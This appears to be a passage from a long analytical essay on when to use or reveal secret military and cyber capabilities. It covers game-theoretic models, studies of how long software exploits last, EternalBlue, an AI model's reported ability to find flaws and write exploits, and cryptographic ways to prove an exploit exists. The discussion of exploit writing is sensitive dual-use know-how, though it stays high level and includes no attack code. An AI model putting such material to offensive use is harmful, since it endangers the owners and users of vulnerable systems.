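In this model, the target finds and repairs the flaw with the same probability every year, whatever is at stake. A real government puts its network defenders on alert in a crisis, which could make an attack less effective when the owner most wants to use it. An owner that expects this has reason to use its secret when less is at stake. Suppose that the target's alertness reduces the gain from an attack by one point on a roll of 4, 5 or 6. In the example with a persistence of 0.95, the owner should then strike on a 3 instead of waiting for a 4.

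Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller theory would let both sides attack, learn and deter. Their model also assumes that the owner's choice doesn't affect the stakes, although a cyberattack could easily start a crisis. Users of the model must estimate indirect gains and losses themselves. After Stuxnet escaped from Natanz, for example, it alerted operators of industrial equipment everywhere, including in the United States, to a danger many had thought hypothetical. It also broke a precedent against sabotaging industry by computer. Axelrod and Iliev suspect that the planners gave these effects too little weight because they didn't expect the worm to get out.

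An older theory deals with a different part of the problem, in which an opponent watches what the owner does and works out what the owner knows. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Aumann explains in *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2005) that from 1965 they worked on the Geneva disarmament negotiations with the Soviet Union, through the Princeton consulting firm Mathematica. Neither side knew how many weapons the other had, and any American proposal might give the Soviets information they could use in later rounds. Aumann and Maschler set out their results in reports between 1966 and 1968, which were hard to obtain until MIT Press published them as a book in 1995.

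### The informed player's dilemma

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains the theory with an example, retold here as a story about a spy who has a secret way into one of two archives, north or south. The guard knows the spy can enter one of them and considers each equally likely. Every night the spy tries one archive and the guard watches one. If the spy tries the archive it can enter while the guard is watching the other, it copies documents worth 1. Otherwise it gets nothing. In the morning the guard learns which archive the spy tried, but not whether it copied anything. The game is zero-sum.

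| | Guard watches south | Guard watches north |
|---|---|---|
| Spy can enter north, and tries north | 1 | 0 |
| Spy can enter north, and tries south | 0 | 0 |
| Spy can enter south, and tries north | 0 | 0 |
| Spy can enter south, and tries south | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one night, the spy should go to the archive they can enter. The guard will be watching the other archive half the time, so the spy's average payoff is 1/2.

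This is a bad plan in a long game. After the first night, the guard knows which archive is vulnerable and watches it every night. The spy gets nothing from then on, so its average gain per night approaches 0.

The spy does better to ignore what it knows and choose an archive each night by tossing a coin. It then tries the archive it can enter half the time, and on half of those nights the guard is watching the other archive, so the spy gets an average of 1/4 a night. The guard learns nothing from watching, because the spy would behave the same way whichever archive it could enter. Aumann and Maschler's theorem implies that no strategy can guarantee the spy more than this in the long run.

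A spy that knows when the game will end can do better by saving its secret for the last night. Over ten nights, using the secret openly from the start brings 0.5 in total and ignoring it brings 2.5. Tossing a coin for nine nights and using the secret on the tenth brings 2.75, because the guard has no later night on which to exploit what it learns. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) restates Aumann and Maschler's general result that, over $N$ rounds, the informed player's total gain exceeds $N$ times its long-run gain per round by at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}$. The extra gain per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

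### How much of a secret to use

In some games the informed player should use its secret openly from the start, and in others it should use only part of the secret. Aumann and Maschler found one rule that covers all these cases. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent assigns to one of two possible facts, such as that the spy can enter the north archive. Let $u(p)$ be the payoff the informed player can guarantee in one round if it ignores what it knows. In the archive game, $u(p) = p(1 - p)$, which is 1/4 when the two facts are equally likely.

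A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of $u$, from one end to the other, traces the concavification of $u$, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. The value of the long game is the height of the string at the opponent's starting belief.

The string shows what the informed player can get by revealing information. If the player bases its actions on its secret, the opponent's belief will sometimes rise and sometimes fall, but on average it will equal the starting belief. The informed player therefore gets an average of the graph's values at points on either side of the starting belief. Revealing information is worthwhile only where the string lies above the graph.

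In the archive game the graph is a hill, so the string lies along it and the spy should reveal nothing. If the graph is a valley, the string runs straight from one end to the other and using the secret fully is best. If the graph has two peaks with a dip between them and the opponent's belief starts in the dip, the player should reveal just enough to move that belief to one of the peaks.

Renault gives an example of this last kind. The informed player chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the entry is the informed player's gain. The true table is equally likely to be either of these:

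$$G_a = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Using the secret fully brings 0 in the long run, because an opponent that learns the table is $G_a$ will choose the middle column every time, and one that learns it is $G_b$ will choose the left. Ignoring the secret also brings 0, because the opponent can choose the right column, where the gains and losses cancel out.

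But suppose the informed player picks the top row with probability 3/4 if the table is $G_a$ and 1/4 if it is $G_b$, then plays the same row forever. An opponent that sees the top row will think $G_a$ is 75 percent likely. The three columns then give the informed player average payoffs of 3, 1 and 1, respectively, so it gets at least 1 on average whatever the opponent does. The bottom row works the same way with the tables reversed. The informed player benefits from its secret while leaving the opponent too uncertain to respond to it fully.

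Aumann told Hart that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". How much this matters for a given secret depends on how well the model's assumptions fit. In the model, the players care only about their average gain over a very long time, so a large gain on the first night makes no difference to them. This is reasonable for years of espionage, but a surprise attack that decides a war is closer to the one-night game.

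So far the hidden fact has also been fixed. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games in which it changes, as when a target rearranges its network from time to time, so what the opponent has learned goes out of date. When the fact is fixed, the informed player can reveal all it is going to reveal at the start and then ignore the rest of what it knows, but when the fact changes, its best strategy typically alternates between periods of silence and periods of disclosure.

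In a zero-sum game, the players have nothing to gain from a deal. Hart observed that when both could gain from one, a player may want to reveal what it knows, and the difficulty is making the other player believe it. Aumann agreed that revealing information can have positive value in such cases.

### Secrets that are about to expire

The owner of a secret that will soon stop working has a reason to use it early. In the die example, reducing persistence from 0.95 to 0.4 changed the best policy from waiting for a 4 to using the secret at once. Similarly, in the archive game, if the game has a less than even chance of continuing for another night, the spy does better to use its secret immediately than to toss a coin and hope for another opportunity.

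This pressure can affect a decision to go to war. In the earlier example, A wins 70 percent of the time with its secret and 50 percent without it, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, so fighting now is worth 0.65 to A. If A waits a year and the secret expires, it can expect a settlement worth about 0.50. If the secret has a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, waiting reduces A's expected payoff by less than 0.01, so A can wait to see whether the dispute cools down or B makes a better offer. If the chance is only 40 percent, waiting reduces the expected payoff by 0.09. Japan's leaders faced a deadline of this kind in February 1904.

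By Fearon's standard, a reason to attack soon doesn't explain a war unless something also prevents a settlement. B would concede up to 0.75 if it knew the odds, but as the secret nears expiry, A has less time to find a way to convince B without exposing it. Even if B believed A, it might promise regular payments and stop making them once the secret had expired, so A would need most of the concessions at once.

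Using a secret before it expires is not always worthwhile. In the die game, an attack always brings some gain, but a real attack may provoke retaliation. If retaliation reduced the gain from each attack by 2 points, an owner with a persistence of 0.4 should wait for a roll of 3 or more, even though the secret would probably expire unused after a low first roll. Governments may let many exploits go out of date for this reason.

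Better defences can make attacks come sooner. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the growing market for zero-days makes each one less persistent, because more people are looking for flaws and may sell what they find to the target. Owners should therefore use their exploits sooner and when less is at stake. A government that announces a major security upgrade for next spring gives any rival with a way into the old system a similar reason to attack early. The upgrade is usually still worth making. In the die example, the fall in persistence from 0.95 to 0.4 reduces the secret's value to its owner from 5.18 to 4.27, so a target whose losses match the owner's gains loses less overall. But the target may be attacked earlier, and it would do better to upgrade without giving a date.

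A crisis can become more dangerous if the target knows about this pressure. If B suspects that A has a secret with a short life, B has reason to expect an attack soon and may consider striking first. A can foresee this, which gives it another reason to hurry. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether such fears could multiply between two rational players who both understood their predicament. An expiring secret can start this process even if neither side wants a war for its own sake.

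Pressure to use a secret can also build in peacetime, because the secret may not last until the next important occasion. Axelrod noted that an owner who expects a long peace may therefore do better to use it now, for example to influence what weapons the other side buys.

Axelrod also applied this reasoning to treaty design. A state that plans to break a disarmament agreement by surprise will want to do so when the stakes are highest. If negotiators divide the agreement into stages of roughly equal importance, no single stage offers enough to justify giving up a valuable secret. Agreements on staged troop withdrawals already take this form.

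## Software exploits: how long they last and what disclosure does to them

Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that the timing of an attack should depend on how long a secret will last, but they had little data. Researchers have since measured the lifetimes of secret software flaws, which is much harder to do for war plans or hidden weapons.

Large programs always contain mistakes, and a few of these let an outsider make the program do something its owner did not allow. A working method of doing this is called an exploit. A flaw is called a zero-day until the people who could repair it learn about it. They can then write a patch, a corrected piece of the program that users install as an update.

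Few weapons lose as much from disclosure as an exploit. German night fighters took weeks to adapt to British radar-jamming foil, and it still protected some bombers after that. A software company can send one patch to every customer, and the exploit stops working on every computer that installs it. Customers don't need new tactics or even an understanding of the flaw. If A shows B an exploit for a common operating system during a dispute and B reports it to the manufacturer, A may also lose the use of it against every other country.

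Even a hint can reduce an exploit's value by showing others where to look. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of two well-known researchers who had been working on Microsoft's antivirus software. Anyone who followed them for a few months could conclude that the software still contained flaws worth looking for. A government that announced it could break into a particular product would give its rivals the same kind of help.

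### How long an exploit lasts

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, obtained the records of a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them, many of which governments use. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, give the group the pseudonym BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, but not another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had found and disclosed the flaws those 207 exploits used.

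From the 127 exploits with reliable dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years after its owner discovers the flaw (confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter last no more than about 18 months, and another quarter last more than 9.5 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted which exploits would last, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference. An owner of many exploits can therefore estimate how quickly they will stop working, but not which ones will stop first.

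Ablon and Bogart also calculated how often outsiders find the same flaws. The result depends on how often the owner discards exploits that have become public. If the owner does so once a year, outsiders will have found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the stock in a typical (median) year. If it does so every 90 days, the figure is 0.87 percent. If it never does, about 40 percent of the stock is public after 14 years.

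The yearly figure seems low for an average life of 6.9 years, which would imply a risk of discovery of about 13.5 percent a year if the risk were constant. The two calculations use different methods, and the yearly rates varied so much that their median probably gives too little weight to years when many flaws were discovered together. In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, the yearly persistence of these exploits was therefore between 0.86 and 0.94, fairly close to the examples in the previous section that involved more patience.

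An exploit can also stop working without anyone discovering it. Of the 207 exploits, 21 relied on flaws that programmers had removed from the latest version of the software while revising it for other reasons. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that this was the most common reason their exploits stopped working. An owner that doesn't keep testing its exploits may threaten a rival with one without realizing that it no longer works.

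The study can't show how often two governments hold the same secret, because it compares BUSBY's stock with flaws that became public, and a rival government that found one of the same flaws would probably keep quiet about it. Ablon and Bogart assumed that public researchers and rival governments find roughly similar flaws, but acknowledged that this was a weak assumption.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

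Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted how many of these flaws more than one party had reported independently.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
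| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60 percent of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the original report.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, covered in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, put the rate of repeat discovery at 15 to 20 percent, against RAND's 6 percent. In *What You See Is What You Get*, published soon afterwards, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. Many of the apparent repeat discoveries in Chrome were automatic reports from Google's own testing system, or several reports from the same person. Herr and Schneier had also applied their rates to an estimate of the number of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA), without public evidence that the agency's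 flaws resembled those in their data. The revised paper dropped that calculation and counted only reports from different parties.

The revised figures could still be too low or too high. They could be too low because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is available, so later discoveries go uncounted. Records are also incomplete. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The figures could be too high because the researchers who report flaws to software companies often use the same tools on the same products, and a flaw that two of them find within a month may be an easy one. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, found repeat discoveries for 17 percent of the most severe flaws reported to it, but for 26 to 28 percent of those in the next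 two grades.

RAND's estimate is probably the better guide to a government's stock, because BUSBY chose its flaws for practical use. But the RAND sample is much smaller, and outsiders can't check it because the data are private, whereas Herr and colleagues published theirs.

The choice of estimate makes only a moderate difference for a single exploit, whose chance of surviving a year is 94 percent at RAND's rate and 78 percent at the Android rate. The choice matters more for an attack that relies on four flaws at once, as Stuxnet did. If each flaw has the same independent risk of rediscovery, the attack's chance of surviving a year is 79 percent at RAND's rate, 58 percent at the overall rate found by Herr and colleagues, and 37 percent at the Android rate.

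### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows, did most of its damage after a patch was available. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

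On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked users out of their files and demanded payment, and it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit in an attack that began in Ukraine and spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at 10 billion dollars. (NotPetya could also spread in other ways, so patching alone would not have prevented all of it.)

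Many organisations had not installed the patch. Some test every update first, in case it interferes with other programs, and some can't easily switch off the machines that need it. Others were running versions of Windows so old that Microsoft no longer routinely patched them. Ablon and Bogart's data include 13 exploits for similarly unsupported products, which they call "immortal" because no patch will be issued.

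Exposure must have removed much of EternalBlue's value to the NSA, since careful targets installed the patch and security companies learned to recognise the tool. But criminals and other governments gained an exploit they had not had before. A government considering whether to reveal an exploit to prove its strength therefore has to consider more than its disclosure loss, because the flaw may also exist in the computers of its own and its allies' hospitals, some of which will be slow to repair it.

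The same leak provides a little evidence about rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that others had previously found and patched only one of five serious flaws in it. They warn against reading much into this, because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock the leak contained.

### Why an exploit makes a poor threat

*Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), by the RAND researcher Martin Libicki, examines whether a state can use its hacking ability to intimidate others. Libicki argued that an effective display has to convince a rival that the capability exists, that the state might use it in the circumstances at hand, and that it would really hurt. The first is the hardest to prove in cyberspace, because what an attacker can do depends on the weaknesses of a particular target. Nuclear powers rarely had to worry about this, because nobody doubted that their bombs worked.

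The most obvious way for an attacker to prove its capability is to break into the rival's network and leave a message there. This proves only that the attacker got in, and damaging a power grid or an air defence system usually takes much more. It also gives the rival's investigators a place to start. The break-in is far more convincing if the attacker can repeat it after the rival has made repairs, since the rival must then conclude that it can't keep the attacker out.

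Libicki saw some use for vaguer displays, because a government that suspects its networks are insecure may become less willing to depend on them or spend heavily on checking them. Similarly, the United States hoped that stealth aircraft would push Moscow into buying air defences. A vague display is less useful in a dispute over a specific demand, where the rival needs to know how much it stands to lose by refusing.

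The problem is most dangerous when the target is a rival's system for controlling nuclear weapons. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that states can advertise their nuclear missiles because an enemy that knows about them still can't be sure of stopping them. This openness reduces the risk that someone will misjudge the balance of power. But states have to hide their means of attacking networks, because a warned enemy can patch or reconfigure its systems. A secret way of disabling nuclear forces therefore undermines the deterrence that openness was meant to provide.

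Suppose B believes its missiles would receive an order to retaliate 95 percent of the time, but A has secretly found a way to reduce this to 40 percent. In a crisis, B stands firm because it thinks A won't risk retaliation, and A stands firm because it thinks retaliation will probably fail. B has no reason to back down unless A reveals the flaw, but then B would repair it. CANOPY WING, the American programme against Soviet military command that Green and Long describe, created the same problem in the 1980s. The danger is greater if A is mistaken. A routine update may have closed A's route into the network without A knowing, as happened to the 21 exploits in the RAND data, and both sides would then stand firm while B's missiles still worked.

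A vague warning might be worse than silence. If B learned only that A might be able to block its orders, it could authorize local commanders to launch without orders from above, or plan to launch at the first sign of an attack. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

States also use cyber threats to discourage attacks on their own networks. Jonathan Welburn, Justin Grana and Karen Schwindt, in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2023), model a defender that threatens retaliation to deter attacks. The defender can't be certain who attacked it, and a potential attacker can't verify the defender's claims about its ability to retaliate.

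Together, these two difficulties can make an attack worthwhile. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and successful retaliation would inflict a loss of 40. The defender correctly identifies an attacker 60 percent of the time. Strong and weak defenders make the same threats, so the attacker estimates a 40 percent chance that retaliation would succeed. Its expected loss is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 40 = 9.6$, slightly less than its gain, so it attacks.

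A strong defender could try to change this by revealing the exploit it would use. If the attacker knew that retaliation would succeed, its expected loss would rise to 24 and it would not attack. But an attacker that has seen the exploit can repair the flaw. If that cuts the chance of successful retaliation to one in three, the attacker's expected loss is only 8, and the defender is worse off than if it had kept the exploit secret.

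The defender might gain more by getting better at identifying attackers. If it can identify them 90 percent of the time, the attacker's expected loss is 14.4, which is enough to deter the attack even if the attacker still doubts that retaliation would succeed. A defender can demonstrate this ability by publicly naming the people behind past attacks. But it has to be careful about the evidence it publishes, as the British government learned when it quoted Soviet telegrams in 1927.

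### What outlasts a single exploit

An exploit is only one part of a state's hacking capability, not the whole of it as this argument assumes. Ablon and Bogart distinguish exploits from implants, which are programs that an intruder leaves behind to keep its access and carry out the operation. A patch closes the original way in but may leave an implant in place. Attackers can also reuse many of their tools with a different exploit.

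The skill of finding flaws and writing exploits lasts even longer. Once BUSBY's researchers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and they finished 71 percent of their exploits within a month. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can obtain an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Some customers ask a supplier to get them into a particular organisation by whatever means it can, rather than asking for a particular exploit.

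A group with this ability has a secret-producing skill: it can generate new secrets when it loses old ones. It can therefore sacrifice an exploit to prove that it has the skill. It would lose least by choosing an exploit that is about to expire anyway, or one for a product that its main rivals don't use. Green and Long's first condition applies here, since an owner with substitutes loses little by showing one weapon. This also explains why Libicki thought a repeated break-in would be so convincing.

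The reply weakens the case that cyber threats are impossible, but it has limits. The 22-day figure doesn't include the search for the flaw, which exploit developers say usually takes longer. A state that gives up its only way into a rival's air defence network during a crisis may not find another in time. Investigators who study the old exploit may also find the implants it was used to install.

Showing general skill at breaking into computers doesn't prove access to a particular system. If A shows that its staff can break into ordinary office computers, B learns little about whether they have reached B's missile command. B probably also assumed already that A's staff were good. A display of general skill will change other people's views most when it comes from a state or group they have underestimated.

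### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could do much of this work without human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used it to find thousands of flaws that appeared to be high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning.

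The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it work. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than 20,000 dollars in total and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than 50 dollars, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about 10,000 dollars and turned up a 16-year-old flaw, among others.

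Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into exploits. Given Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of a real browser's protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

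After several thousand scans of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model had found many flaws but no way to exploit any of them remotely. Its successful Linux exploits required the attacker to have some access to the computer already. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud computing customers separate from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it.

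When Carlini and colleagues published their account, more than 99 percent of the flaws had not been patched. Many developers had not yet heard about the flaws in their software, so the figure does not show that they were slow to respond. Anthropic had been searching for only a few weeks, and it paid outside experts to check serious findings before reporting them, so as not to overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of the software.

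Because of the same delay, outsiders could check only a small part of the claim. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April. By then, the experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. That supports the estimate of thousands of serious flaws, but the estimate is an extrapolation by a company with an interest in showing what its model can do.

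Known flaws may matter more than new ones in the short run. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 Linux flaws disclosed by developers in 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say this work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks for each flaw. They describe a patch as "a roadmap to the bug", because an attacker can study what the developers changed.

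### Faster discovery and slow repair

AI tools shorten an exploit's life by making it more likely that someone else will find the secret flaw and have it repaired, but they also extend that life by making it easier to attack computers that have not yet received the repair.

We have good reason to expect faster rediscovery. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg had survived for decades, like the long-lived quarter of BUSBY's exploits, and an owner might have expected them to last years more. RAND's low rate may also have depended on people searching in different ways. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers and public researchers look for different flaws with different techniques. If both groups start using the same few AI models, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues had to assign each run of their model to a different file, partly to avoid finding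 the same flaw hundreds of times.

This is indirect evidence, and it doesn't provide a new rediscovery rate. Calculating one would require comparing the model's findings with a government's secret stock, or at least with other models' findings. But the 2017 rates come from a time when searching was slow and required scarce experts, so a government that still relied on them would probably overestimate how long its exploits will last.

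The second effect depends on how quickly people install patches, and attackers were already moving faster than they were before Mythos Preview. Security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited. The gap should widen as exploits become easier to write, because attackers will be able to use many more patches to write them, including patches for flaws that used to be too much trouble.

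Both effects reduce what an owner loses by disclosing an exploit. Suppose an exploit would add 20 percentage points to A's chance of winning a conflict a year from now, and that this advantage shrinks in proportion to the share of B's computers that have the patch. The expected disclosure loss is then

$$20 \times P \times r$$

where $P$ is the chance that the secret would have lasted the year and $r$ is the share of computers that B repairs after disclosure. With RAND's rediscovery rate and a B that repairs 90 percent of its computers, the loss is about 17 points. If AI tools cut $P$ to 50 percent and B manages to repair only 70 percent, the loss is 7 points. A secret that would soon have expired is worth less to protect, and one that still works on many computers after disclosure has not lost all its value.

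The last two percentages are invented, and they may not suit the targets that matter most in a war. A military command that knows about a flaw in its network has more reason to repair it quickly than a hospital or a small company does, but it may be less able to if its equipment is old or has to run without interruption. An exploit's owner would need to know which of these is true of its rival before it could estimate $r$.

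A smaller disclosure loss makes it easier for A to prove its strength to B. But disclosure still makes everyone else whose computers lack the patch easier to attack, as happened with EternalBlue. An owner that expects its secrets to expire soon also has more reason to use them early, as in the die game.

Anthropic responded by trying to help defenders repair as many flaws as possible before similar models became widely available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave early access to Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. If the project works, many secret exploits that governments and criminals now hold will stop working, even though nobody was looking for the particular flaws they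 use.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random data to see whether it crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but they became a standard tool for finding flaws before release. A developer who searches new code with an AI model before publishing it could remove many flaws before anyone can hoard them.

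The comparison is less reassuring about software that people already use. Finding flaws was the hard part when experts had to do it by hand, but somebody still has to check each report, write a patch that doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise companies to release patches sooner and users to turn on automatic updates. That won't help devices that can't receive updates or products whose makers have gone out of business.

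Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose. The project's page, which the company updated on 6 October 2026, does not give a total for the flaws repaired. In the update, Anthropic announced wider access to its most capable models. Qualified security professionals can apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions on security work. Each new user might find and report a flaw that some government is keeping secret.

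## Proving possession without giving away the details

A and B could settle their dispute if B learned A's chance of winning and nothing else. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on the closely related problem of convincing a suspicious stranger that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. Their methods work for claims about files and computer programs, and physicists have adapted one to nuclear warheads.

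### Publishing a fingerprint now and the document later

The simplest method is a hash commitment. A hash function is a public recipe that turns any document into a number of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a very different number, and nobody knows a practical way to get from the number back to the document. The owner of a secret writes it down, publishes the hash and keeps the document private. When the owner later publishes the document, anyone can hash it and check that the numbers match, which proves that the document existed, unchanged, when the hash appeared.

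A short or predictable document needs extra protection. If an army published the hash of a one-word document naming its landing site, the enemy could hash the name of every plausible beach and see which one matched. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it reveals the document.

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues used commitments for some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found but they could not yet describe. They published 15 hashes with short labels, such as a lock screen bypass on a smartphone. They describe each one simply as the hash of a document. Even if they added no random number, the omission matters little because nobody could guess the exact text of a technical report or a working exploit. The hash function must also make it impractical to prepare two documents with the same hash and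 later reveal whichever is more convenient. With the 224-bit version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used, finding such a pair would take about $2^{112}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. For flaws it had reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. On 17 July the page still showed only the hashes, which was within the deadline for any flaw reported after 4 March. It is unclear how many documents the company has published since then.

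A commitment proves nothing about the quality of its contents until the owner opens it. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A weak state can hash a blank page, so B learns no more from A's hash than from an unsupported claim. Once A opens the document, B has the details, so a single commitment does not help the two sides settle while the secret still works.

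A series of commitments could help more. Suppose A publishes hashes of ten exploits every January and opens them once the software companies have repaired the flaws. B then knows that A had all ten in January and didn't write them after the patches came out by studying what the developers had changed. B can reasonably guess that A has some working exploits now. The series is evidence that A is good at finding exploits, and it reveals only those whose flaws have already been repaired. A has to open every hash, because otherwise it could commit to a hundred guesses about where a flaw might be and open only the correct ones.

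### Proving a claim about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets A convince B without revealing the secret, so the secret still works. Suppose B is colour-blind and has two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. A wants to prove that they are different without revealing which is red. B takes one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them where they are. He then shows them to A, who tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, A is right every time. If they are identical, A can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

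Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, a survey of proof systems for blockchains, list the three properties that such a procedure needs:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover always convinces the checker.
- *Soundness*: a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of something false.
- *Zero knowledge*: the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

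The game with the balls has the third property because A only tells B whether B swapped them, which B already knew. B could have written out the whole conversation himself, so he can't have learned from it which ball is red.

Modern systems can also prove what a computer program output without revealing its private inputs. In an example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a program reads two private numbers and publishes their sum. A proof that the program ran correctly and printed 5 does not reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. However, this proof doesn't demonstrate any special capability, since anyone can find two numbers that add up to 5. To do that, it would have to prove a statement that only the owner of a valuable secret could satisfy, and most of the difficulty is in writing such a statement.

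### Turning a software flaw into a statement

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that writes this kind of statement for software flaws. The prover and the checker both have the program, and the prover also has a secret input, such as a malformed image file, that makes it misbehave. The prover claims that some input triggers a flaw of a stated type within a stated number of steps.

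Cheesecloth first translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, which sets one flag if the run breaks the computer's rules and a second flag if the flaw occurs. The prover has to show that it knows an input for which the run ends with only the second flag set. Cheesecloth turns this claim into a huge set of equations. Some check that each step follows correctly from the one before, and others check that each read from memory returns what the program last wrote there. The prover's secret solution to the equations is a full record of the run. The two sides then exchange messages until the checker is satisfied that the prover has a solution, without seeing it.

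The tool also needs an exact definition of a flaw. For memory errors, it tracks which parts of memory the program may use and sets the second flag when the program touches any other part. An ordinary run might miss the error, because a stray write can land by chance on memory in use for something else. The prover may therefore choose the memory layout, but the equations prevent it from creating a false error, for example by giving two objects the same space.

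Information leaks are harder to define. Most security tools warn that a program may leak, and a false alarm does little harm, but a proof has to establish that the program does leak. Cheesecloth labels each piece of data with its owner and tracks the label as the program runs. If the program does anything that makes the ownership uncertain, the tool stops counting that data as evidence, so it will miss some real leaks but won't report a false one.

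Cuéllar and colleagues tried the tool on three flaws that developers had already repaired. One was in GRIT, a small program that converts images for a games console, and another was in the video program FFmpeg. The third was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message together with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. In the test, one user logged in with a password, and another user's secret request then retrieved it.

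| Program | Steps in the run | Running time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

These times come from a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers also had to prepare the cases by hand. For FFmpeg they split the program into parts so that the tool could simplify the ones that handled no secret data, and for OpenSSL they marked where passwords entered the program and where data left it. Even so, a day and a half is a short time to wait for a proof that could prevent a war.

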